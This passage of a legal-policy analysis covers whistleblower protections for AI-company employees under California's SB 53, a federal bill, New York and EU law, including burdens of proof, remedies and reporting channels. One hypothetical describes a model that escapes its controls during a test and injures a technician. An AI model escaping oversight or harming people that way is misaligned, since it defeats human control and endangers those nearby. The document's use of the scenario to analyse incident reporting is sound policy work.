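The bill's own time limits are much longer, but they apply only to step 4. The U.S. Senate text bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee learned the important facts, and in any case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues use the later of the first two dates. The bill doesn't say which applies, and a company could argue that either date ends the claim, although the ten-year limit would then have no purpose. The 90-day deadline for complaining to the department matters more, because the engineer cannot sue without complaining first. Someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer, believing they have six years, could lose the claim.

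### What each side must prove

SB 53 and the federal bill both use a "contributing factor" test. The engineer must show that the report probably helped cause the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than "more likely than not", though courts don't give it an exact number. Suppose a judge concludes that the report played some part in the dismissal, but that there is a 60 percent chance the engineer would have lost the job because of the reorganisation alone. The engineer should win, because 60 percent is below the standard the company has to meet.

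California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, also uses the contributing-factor test. The California Supreme Court applied that test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) and rejected an older one that was easier on employers, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to the state's employment rules.

The federal bill expressly applies these burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but does not mention them for lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which takes the same burdens from the aviation law, applies them in court too. A judge would probably read the AI bill the same way, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

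### Murray v. UBS

Sarbanes-Oxley cases are therefore a good guide to how the test would work for AI employees. The most important recent case concerns Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS who wrote about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to write his reports independently. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted, and later recommended removing him from the job despite a recent strong review. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025) reports that UBS has said he lost his job in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of positions.

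A jury found for Murray in 2017 and awarded him $903,300. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent (roughly, personal hostility). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2024. An employer that treats a whistleblower worse because of the report breaks the law even if it feels no hostility, according to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

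This matters for AI companies because a manager may retaliate without hostility. A manager could respect an engineer but decide that someone who talks to the Attorney General can't be trusted with unreleased models. Firing the engineer for that reason would still be retaliation.

UBS had warned that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that an employer can defend itself by showing it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. It acknowledged that Congress designed the test to favour employees.

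Murray still lost his award in February 2025, when the Second Circuit voted two to one to throw out the verdict again. It did so because the trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor need only have "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Under *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a report must actually help cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. In that case the report affected how the dismissal came about, even if it was no part of the reason for it.

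The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025. In February 2026 the trial judge ordered a full retrial, and the parties settled the following month, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) described the lawsuit as 14 years old.

An AI company employee in San Francisco might face a slightly easier test. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and several other federal appeals courts have described a contributing factor as one that tends to affect the decision in any way. The Second Circuit noted that none of those courts had considered whether to use that wording in jury instructions. California's state courts would ultimately decide the test for claims under SB 53.

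### California's 90-day presumption

Timing is often a worker's best evidence, since the company holds the emails and personnel files. California's SB 497, signed in 2023, presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *Protected employee conduct* (2023), the worker has to show only that the employer knew of the act and punished them within that period. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason. If it does, the worker has to show that the reason is a pretext.

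The presumption covers only some protected activity, although Gitau and colleagues describe it as if it covered all of it. The California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), as enacted, places the presumption in the equal pay law and in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which protects conduct described in Chapter 5. That chapter includes section 1102.5. The Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, put its whistleblower sections in a new Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not name.

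An engineer who reported that the company had broken its own safety framework could probably use the presumption, because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law would have to rely on a catch-all phrase in section 98.6 that protects the exercise of "any rights afforded them". Courts have read this phrase to mean rights under the Labor Code, which now include those in SB 53, so the argument is decent but untested.

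The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers' groups opposed the presumption. They argued that courts already consider timing, and that a gap of less than 90 days may prove little if, for example, the employee received a raise in between. Opponents of such presumptions also say they let bad employees misbehave with impunity. The committee answered that an employer can still fire a worker caught stealing the day after making a complaint, because proof of the theft easily rebuts the presumption.

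Poor performance is harder to prove than theft, particularly in research, where a good engineer can go months without a result. But a company that reviews its staff honestly will usually have records of poor performance from before the employee's report. The presumption mainly hurts companies that have no such records, or whose records praise the person they fired. An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to retaliate.

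### How often complaints succeed

Most complaints to labour agencies have failed. When California's legislature was considering SB 497, the bill's author cited state figures showing that the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90 percent of retaliation claims. The author blamed the burden of proof, although some of those claims must have been weak. Few of the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to the federal Labor Department succeeded either.

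Neither record is a good guide to how AI employees will fare, because the early federal cases predate Congress's decision to cover subsidiaries and the California figure predates the presumption. They suggest that the right to take a case out of the agency after 180 days is valuable. But using that right doesn't guarantee a quick result, as Murray's case shows, and a company can wait much longer than an employee without a salary.

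### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking. Aschenbrenner has said that he shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. He has also said that OpenAI told him a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to board members about the company's weak security. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his firing.

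Under the contributing-factor test, he could win even if the leak was also a real reason for firing him. If the memo played a part, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired someone who shared the same document but never wrote the memo. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared documents. No AI whistleblower law existed at the time, but the federal bill would cover a memo like his if it described lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

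In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger whistleblower laws. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies this.

The timing would help her in California, but only if the law protected what she said. Harm to children from a consumer product is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably need to have reported a violation of some other law. The federal bill might cover her concerns as a danger to public safety or health that the company neglected. Even then, OpenAI could win by proving that she discriminated as alleged and showing that it fires other executives for similar conduct. Outsiders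 can't tell from the two accounts which is true.

### What a winning employee receives

| | California | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the job | Available | Yes, with the same seniority |
| Lost pay | Lost wages with interest | Double back pay with interest |
| Other losses | Damages | Compensatory damages |
| Order before the case ends | Court injunction | Reinstatement after the Labor Department's first finding |
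| Legal fees | A court may award them | Yes |
| Civil penalty | Up to $10,000, paid to the employee | None |

The California column combines several laws. Section 1107.1 provides for injunctions and legal fees, and Greenberg Traurig adds that covered employees can sue for damages. The older provisions in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) let the Labor Commissioner order reinstatement and lost wages.

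Legal fees can exceed the award. Murray's came to $1.77 million, nearly twice what the jury gave him, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). He would have lost money despite winning at trial if UBS had not at first been required to pay those fees.

The injunction may be California's most useful remedy. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An engineer who gets their job back in this way would normally keep earning equity and, if they have a work visa, keep their sponsor. The company can still discipline or dismiss them for unrelated conduct, including poor work. It might also be able to pay the engineer to do nothing and keep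 them away from its models.

Illinois and Connecticut have followed California's rules on retaliation, but Illinois, unlike California, does not let employees sue under its law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An employee there would need to use the state's general Whistleblower Act to sue for their own losses. The firm also notes that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers since October 1, 2026.

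### Why double back pay may be too little

Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds for AI company employees, because much of their compensation is equity. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a partner organisation, cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic had median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent in equity.

Suppose the company fires such an engineer just after granting equity that would have vested evenly over four years. The engineer spends a year without work, then finds a job with the same cash salary but no equity. Assume that the shares keep their value and that a court counts only cash as back pay. The figures below ignore tax, interest and other damages.

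| | 44% of pay in equity | 57% of pay in equity |
|---|---|---|
| One year's lost cash pay | $312,000 | $240,000 |
| Four years' lost equity | $980,000 | $1,270,000 |
| Total loss | $1,292,000 | $1,510,000 |
| Double cash back pay | $624,000 | $479,000 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 48% | 32% |

Double cash back pay is worth less than the lost equity alone in both cases. If the court also counted the equity that would have vested during the year without work, the engineer would receive about $1.1 million, or 74 to 86 percent of the loss. A California court that refused damages for equity might repay lost cash wages only once, which would cover 16 to 24 percent of the loss.

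The loss depends heavily on these assumptions. Most new employers in the industry would offer some equity, which would reduce it. An engineer halfway through the grant would lose half as much, and one out of work for several years would receive far more back pay. Reinstatement could remove most of the loss by restoring the grant. But shares in a successful AI company can multiply in value over four years, and the engineer would miss that growth too.

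Whether a court would count unvested equity is uncertain. The engineer would have earned it only by staying, and often cannot point to a market price. Gitau and colleagues report that courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options but have also called such damages speculative and dependent on the facts. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court held that stock options are not wages. That ruling makes it harder to claim equity as lost wages, but a court might still count it in compensatory damages, which the federal bill also provides.

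Gitau and colleagues would amend the bill so that double back pay expressly includes "equity or equity-like compensation". Companies could fairly object to doubling an asset whose value might have collapsed. To meet this objection, Congress could restore the grant itself, so that the employee gains or loses with other equity holders. The employee would then be no worse off for having reported, and would not be rewarded for a lucky guess about the share price.

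### A $10,000 penalty

California's civil penalty for retaliation is capped at $10,000 per employee for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, the cap is 0.002 percent of revenue. LawAI contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. The maximum penalty for publishing a false statement about safeguards is therefore a hundred times larger than the maximum for firing an employee who reported it.

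LawAI thinks a lawsuit for damages could still deter companies, and this seems right for small ones. But Gitau and colleagues doubt that a $600,000 payout would matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Bad publicity and the loss of other researchers may well hurt such a company more than any court award, but only if the public hears about the case, and arbitration makes that less likely.

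### Fines, criminal penalties and visa protection

Gitau and colleagues propose three additions to the federal bill: fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, criminal penalties for individual managers, and temporary permission for visa holders to stay in the country. The natural objection is that stronger remedies reward weak claims and make managers afraid to dismiss people who do poor work. Existing law does little to deter false claims, since the Labor Department can order an employee whose complaint it finds frivolous or made in bad faith to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

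For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million. The government would collect it, so employees would have no direct reason to bring weak claims, but the threat of a fine could still push companies to settle such claims. Under the present contributing-factor test, a company that was 60 percent likely to have dismissed the engineer anyway should still compensate them, but a $50 million fine on that evidence would be hard to defend. Congress could keep this test for compensation and require stronger proof, such as clear and convincing evidence of deliberate retaliation, before the department imposes a fine based on revenue.

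The criminal proposal already requires stronger proof. It would punish only people who knowingly and willfully retaliate, with up to one year in prison, or up to five if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Federal law already allows up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but this does not cover most whistleblowers. A weak claim would rarely lead to a conviction, but managers might still put off justified dismissals to avoid the risk of an investigation. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope that the threat alone will deter managers, but it may stop deterring them if prosecutors never act on it.

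Visa protection is the most open to abuse. An engineer on a work visa who expects to be dismissed for poor performance could file a report and gain the two-year stay if the Department of Homeland Security found the claim of retaliation credible. The proposal would not require the company to keep employing the engineer, who would also have to provide documentary evidence of both the report and what the employer did next. Congress could also require the report to predate the first written warning about the engineer's work. That would exclude most opportunistic reports, but also some honest ones from people whose managers had already begun to criticise them.

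## Where a report can go and what the recipient can do with it

Whistleblower laws list the people and offices to which an employee may report, and an employee who tells anyone else may have no protection. A recipient who can't demand documents or order a change may be unable to do much with a report.

The table shows which recipients each law covers, assuming that the employee and the subject of the report qualify.

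| Recipient | SB 53 § 1107.1 | California § 1102.5 | New York § 740 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| The state office that receives companies' incident reports | No | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| A federal regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear outside a formal inquiry | Yes | Yes |
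| A journalist or the public | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |

### A manager

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct it. A manager can often do more than any official, and sooner, such as repeating a test or holding back a release the same day. But the manager may also dismiss the results as noise, as the engineer's manager did, and usually has no duty to tell the state.

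Telling a trusted colleague on another team is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 if that colleague has no authority over the problem. The federal bill covers reports to a coworker whom the whistleblower believes has the necessary authority, even if that belief is mistaken.

Some laws don't protect employees who report only to managers. The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to court. But Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this definition excluded him. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day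 deadline for complaining to the Labor Department.

Somers had raised the problem internally first, as most companies ask their staff to do. SB 53 and the federal AI bill would protect an employee in his position because both name managers as recipients. But both leave out other recipients, and the ruling suggests that an employee who reports to someone a statute doesn't list could go unprotected, even if the choice was sensible, because a court may enforce the list as written.

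### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must send the person who made a report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

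These rules make it harder for one manager to bury a report. Directors can postpone a release or replace the executive responsible for it. But if the engineer reports a week after one quarterly update, the directors may not hear about the results for almost three months, and the model could be on sale by then. The monthly updates may help more, because an engineer who learns from them that the company has closed the matter can go to the state.

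SB 53 does not specify who at the company reads internal reports first. LawAI warns that employees may avoid a channel run by company lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. Anonymity may also offer little protection. If a report describes test results that only four people saw, the company can narrow the source to those four, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it to look for the source.

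Companies must tell staff about their rights, and the National Law Review lists workplace notices, notices to new employees and an annual written notice that employees acknowledge. LawAI thinks the general statute protects all employees who use the internal channel to report violations, but a company might give only covered employees access to that channel.

From January 2027, Illinois will require the same monthly and quarterly updates as California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going beyond California's rules. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

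### California's two offices

In California, companies file incident reports and summaries of internal risk with the Office of Emergency Services. But a covered employee who goes outside the company to report a danger that breaks no law is protected only when reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employee warnings to other state agencies, but does not require them to. Suppose a company tells the Office of Emergency Services that a model escaped its controls during a test and injured a technician. An engineer knows that the same fault could let the model interfere with a chemical plant, a risk the company did not mention, and warns the Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services then has the incident report, while the Attorney General has the information that shows how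 serious the incident was.

The engineer could instead send the warning to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires the Office to accept incident reports from the public, but the Office only has to review those from companies. The engineer's job protection would then depend on section 1102.5, which covers reports of legal violations. That section protects an employee who tells the Office that the company failed to file an incident report, but probably not one who tells it about a danger that breaks no law.

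The Office also seems a weak recipient, since LawAI finds that it has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Illinois similarly divides reports between its emergency management agency and its attorney general, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the agency must administer the law in consultation with the attorney general, which should make it easier to combine the two kinds of report.

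### What California's Attorney General can do about a lawful danger

The Attorney General can investigate the engineer's company even if it has broken no law. As head of a state department, the Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses in an investigation under California law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that investigators do not have to bring charges first. They may act on suspicion, or to confirm that nobody is breaking the law, as long as the subject is within their authority and the material is relevant.

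The Attorney General will often have a legal question to investigate, because reports of danger tend to contradict something the company has published. The engineer's company stated that its safeguards worked, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An honest mistake may bring no penalty, but good faith would be much harder to claim if the company repeated the statement after investigators had shown it the results.

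Investigators can also use the employee's report to decide what to ask for. A company can argue for months about a demand for every safety incident, as California's dispute with OpenAI suggests, but a demand for one test run on a particular date would be hard to misunderstand.

The Attorney General has no clear power to make the company fix or withdraw the model. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, and LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has violated a law. The state's unfair competition law might help, since it covers unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones and allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction. But using it against a model that has not yet hurt anyone would be new, and a judge might be reluctant to decide how safe a model must be when the legislature chose not to.

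The Attorney General could also pass the report to another government authority. The office runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority, but there may not be one when an AI model poses a danger that breaks no law. LawAI found that no federal body had established jurisdiction over these risks.

Someone must also be able to judge the evidence. A lawyer can tell whether a company filed a report on time, but it takes a specialist to decide whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon. LawAI recommends that both California offices obtain outside expertise and work closely together. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independently auditing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Those auditors might eventually supply some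 of the expertise, if the Attorney General can use them.

### New York's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her alert was addressed to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a company or investigation.

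The alert invited reports of unsafe practices, but the powers it described concern illegal ones. James can enforce the RAISE Act once it takes effect, and already enforces the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security. Her office also has authority over privacy violations, fraud and hacking, including alleged violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A report that a company's model had broken into another company's computers could fall under several of these laws. The engineer's biosecurity results fit them less well, unless they show the company misled someone.

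Section 740 normally requires employees to try to tell a supervisor first. An engineer who answers the appeal by going straight to the portal, and whose employer later identifies them, may therefore have to show that an exception applied. A worker employed in another state may not be able to use section 740 at all.

New York also divides the work between two offices. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, receives companies' incident reports and can impose penalties for some disclosure failures. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the Attorney General sues over more serious violations, seeking up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

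In November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigators in her office. Whistleblowers' tips go to the same office, so having its own AI staff should make it a better place to report than most state offices.

Both offices are very new. The Attorney General's unit was hiring in November (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026). Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, a technology lawyer, only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other states may also find hiring difficult. In a November survey cited by StateScoop, 75 percent of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge for their states' AI programmes, though it covered governments' own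 use of AI, not enforcement.

### Federal agencies and the FRONTIER Act's channel

Federal agencies can act on the parts of a report that fall under the laws they enforce. The SEC can subpoena documents if a company may have misled investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand them if a company may have deceived customers. Neither agency's main job is to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but the department set it up to work with companies through voluntary agreements.

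The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, but it would not give those agencies new powers over AI models. It does not name state attorneys general, so an engineer who reported to California's attorney general would still depend on state law for protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators and attorneys general to the bill's list of recipients.

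The FRONTIER Act would create a stronger recipient, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could decide whether to review one from anybody else. An employee who reported independently of the company would count as a member of the public, so the Under Secretary could lawfully choose not to review the report.

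The channel would also exclude many early warnings because it accepts only reports of incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control. The engineer's test results, which show that safeguards fail one time in five, would not qualify because they are only evidence that an incident could happen. The bill creates a separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk, but only large developers may use it. The Under Secretary might read the engineer's results anyway, but the bill doesn't require it.

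If officials did take up the results, the Commerce Department could do more than any state office. The Under Secretary would have unredacted copies of reports that developers had published with redactions, and could check the engineer's account against them. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

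Because the bill does not forbid retaliation, employees who use the channel would depend on other laws for protection. In California, SB 53 and section 1102.5 could provide much of that protection, because the Commerce Department is both a federal authority and a government agency. In a state with a weaker law, an employee might have no claim against an employer that fired them for reporting.

### Congress

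Congress can investigate dangers that no agency regulates. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, as long as the inquiry could inform legislation. But members cannot issue subpoenas on their own. When Senator Grassley questioned OpenAI about its employment agreements in 2024, his party was in the minority, so he could not compel the company to answer. Even a committee cannot order a company to fix a model, although a public hearing may persuade it to.

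The federal bill would protect a report to any member or committee of Congress. SB 53 protects an employee who tells a "federal authority" about a danger, but it does not define the term, and LawAI warns that the term may not cover members of Congress. A California engineer who tells a senator about a danger that breaks no law might therefore have no protection under SB 53. The engineer would be more likely to be protected if they told a federal agency, even one with no power to act on the information.

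### The European Union's three routes

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Workers can report to their organisation or directly to a public authority. Either recipient must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and explain what it has done within three months, although an authority can take six months in justified cases.

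The directive also protects workers who go public, if they meet one of these conditions:

1. They have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

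In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously, and staff can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the Office on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

The EU AI Office can do far more with a tip than California's Attorney General can. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that knowingly left its biosecurity safeguards weak might therefore be violating the Act even if it never made a false statement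 about them.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU's reporting tool but probably can't rely on the directive's job protection. Member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, which would not normally stop a dismissal in California. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5's "government or law enforcement agency" includes them. Reporting to the EU may therefore be one of the engineer's riskiest options, even though no other recipient has as much power over the model.

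### Whether to protect going public

Gitau and colleagues propose adding protection for public disclosure to the federal bill. Employees would be protected if they had reported internally or externally without adequate action, or if they reasonably believed that a serious danger was imminent or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover disclosure of classified information. They argue that this would let companies innovate with fewer rules, because employees could alert the public if a serious risk arose.

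Federal employees have had some legal protection for public disclosures for decades, but employees of private companies generally have not. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the government planned to remove marshals from some overnight flights during a hijacking alert. He complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. The government reversed the plan within about a day, after members of Congress objected. It later fired MacLean, but in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that whistleblower law covered his disclosure, because no statute had prohibited it.

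MacLean's disclosure worked quickly after official complaints had failed. But it also revealed to potential hijackers which kinds of flights would lack marshals, and would have been much more dangerous if the government had kept to its plan.

The case for protecting public disclosure as a last resort is strongest where no official can order a change, as with most lawful AI dangers in the United States. Publicity can change a company's conduct when regulators can't. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after press coverage, before any authority had ruled on them. Conditions on protection could also make employees more careful. An engineer who is determined to go to a newspaper now gains no protection for that disclosure by telling the Attorney General first. Under a rule like the EU's, trying the authorities first could allow the later disclosure to be protected.

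The main argument against protecting public disclosures is that nobody can take them back. An investigator can quietly close a report that turns out to be wrong, but a mistaken newspaper story may damage a company for years. An accurate story can also do harm, even if it leaves out the technical details, because attackers who read that persistent users get past a model's safeguards one time in five have a reason to keep trying. Companies might also respond by showing test results to fewer employees, so fewer would be able to notice a problem.

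Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning whatever channel the employee uses. This is persuasive for someone like Somers, who told his managers instead of the SEC, but less so for a report containing dangerous details, because sending those to a newspaper creates a risk that sending them to a regulator largely avoids.

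The conditions that Gitau and colleagues propose are also too loose. Unlike the EU's first condition, theirs would let an employee go public after trying only the company's internal channel. Their futility condition, though meant for unusual cases, could cover nearly every danger that breaks no law, since an employee could point out that no American official has clear power to order a fix.

Congress could require employees to report to an authority first and then wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before going public, unless the danger was imminent. It could also protect only the disclosure of what the public needs to know. An engineer might then reveal that a test had contradicted the company's published statement and that officials had known for a month, but not the questions that defeated the safeguards. Even this would encourage attackers somewhat. Giving a regulator the power to order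 a fix would reduce that risk, because fewer employees would need to go public.

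## Keeping dangerous and secret details contained

An employee who reports to an authority instead of a newspaper relies on that authority to keep the dangerous parts of the report secret. The law helps protect that secrecy but leaves gaps. It is usually safer to tell an investigator where the evidence is than to send it.

### What a report might expose

| Detail | Who could misuse it | How long it stays sensitive | What a first report can give instead |
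|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for a weapon | Someone planning an attack | Indefinitely | The kind of weapon, and which test found the problem |
| An unpatched security flaw | Hackers | Until the company fixes it | The system affected and how serious the flaw is |
| Model weights | Thieves and foreign governments | As long as the model is useful | The model's name and version |
| Training methods | Rivals | Until rivals work them out | The title of the internal document that describes them |
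| Personal data, such as users' conversations | Fraudsters and blackmailers | Often for years | The number of people affected |
| The reporter's identity | The employer | For much of a career | A lawyer or anonymous account that can take questions |

A company can safely publish most security flaws once it has fixed them, but no fix makes it safe to publish instructions for making a weapon. Different kinds of sensitive details also tend to be in the same file. A test log may contain the questions that got past a model's safeguards, the dangerous answers and the name of the person who ran the test, so an employee who sends the whole log discloses all three.

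### Where a confidential report can leak

A company has to leave out of its public safety report any details that a malicious reader could misuse. An employee who writes to one investigator can include more, because the investigator needs some detail to check the claim and has a duty to handle it carefully. But if the employee's report leaks, a malicious reader may see those details.

Employers often monitor work email accounts and devices, so they may identify an employee who sends a report from one before any official opens it. Mark MacGann, who leaked internal documents about Uber, said in a webinar covered by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that surveillance of employees now makes it impossible to carry away suitcases of hard drives as he did. A personal account avoids the employer's email system but leaves copies with the email provider and the recipient.

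The recipient's staff may forward the report too widely, or hackers may steal it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Most state offices are probably no better defended than that agency was.

Lawsuits can also expose dangerous or secret details, because an employee who sues over a dismissal normally has to show the court what they reported. California courts presume that their records are open, and a judge must find an overriding reason to seal one. Sealing a record also doesn't protect it from hackers. After a breach of the federal courts' electronic filing system, the judiciary told courts in January 2021 to accept their most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device.

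Whether a report to Congress stays secret depends on whoever receives it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they reveal in a speech or hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

Under the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, the Attorney General may send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The Attorney General must first "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and trade secrets, but may send the report anyway. The law limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but only when a report is about a company's internal use of models, so there is no such express limit for a warning about a model already on sale.

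Critics can fairly object to sending the test log to officials without secure systems, on the grounds that those officials should not hold any weapon-related information. The objection is much weaker against sending a page that states which log to read. Illinois's rules for outside auditors show how an investigator might read the log. Under the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, a company must let its auditor see unredacted material, but can require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An investigator could work the same way and leave with only a conclusion.

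The drawback is that the company keeps the evidence and could alter or delete it. A prompt subpoena would help, since anyone who then destroyed the log could face criminal charges.

### What companies can black out

SB 315 copies SB 53's rule on redacting published documents. Under both laws, a redaction must be "necessary" for a permitted purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. Neither law requires the company to automatically send the state the unredacted version.

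The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would require companies to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. But the U.S. House text would also let companies redact more. It adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what they may protect, which could cover most of what a company writes about its safeguards, and it drops the word "necessary" for transparency reports.

Companies may be tempted to call information hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. The biosecurity results are a hard case, because publishing that safeguards fail one time in five would embarrass the company and might also encourage attackers. A company could honestly handle this by disclosing that the safeguards missed their target and redacting the failure rate. It could not justify redacting a manager's dismissal of the results as noise on security grounds, since attackers could not use that information.

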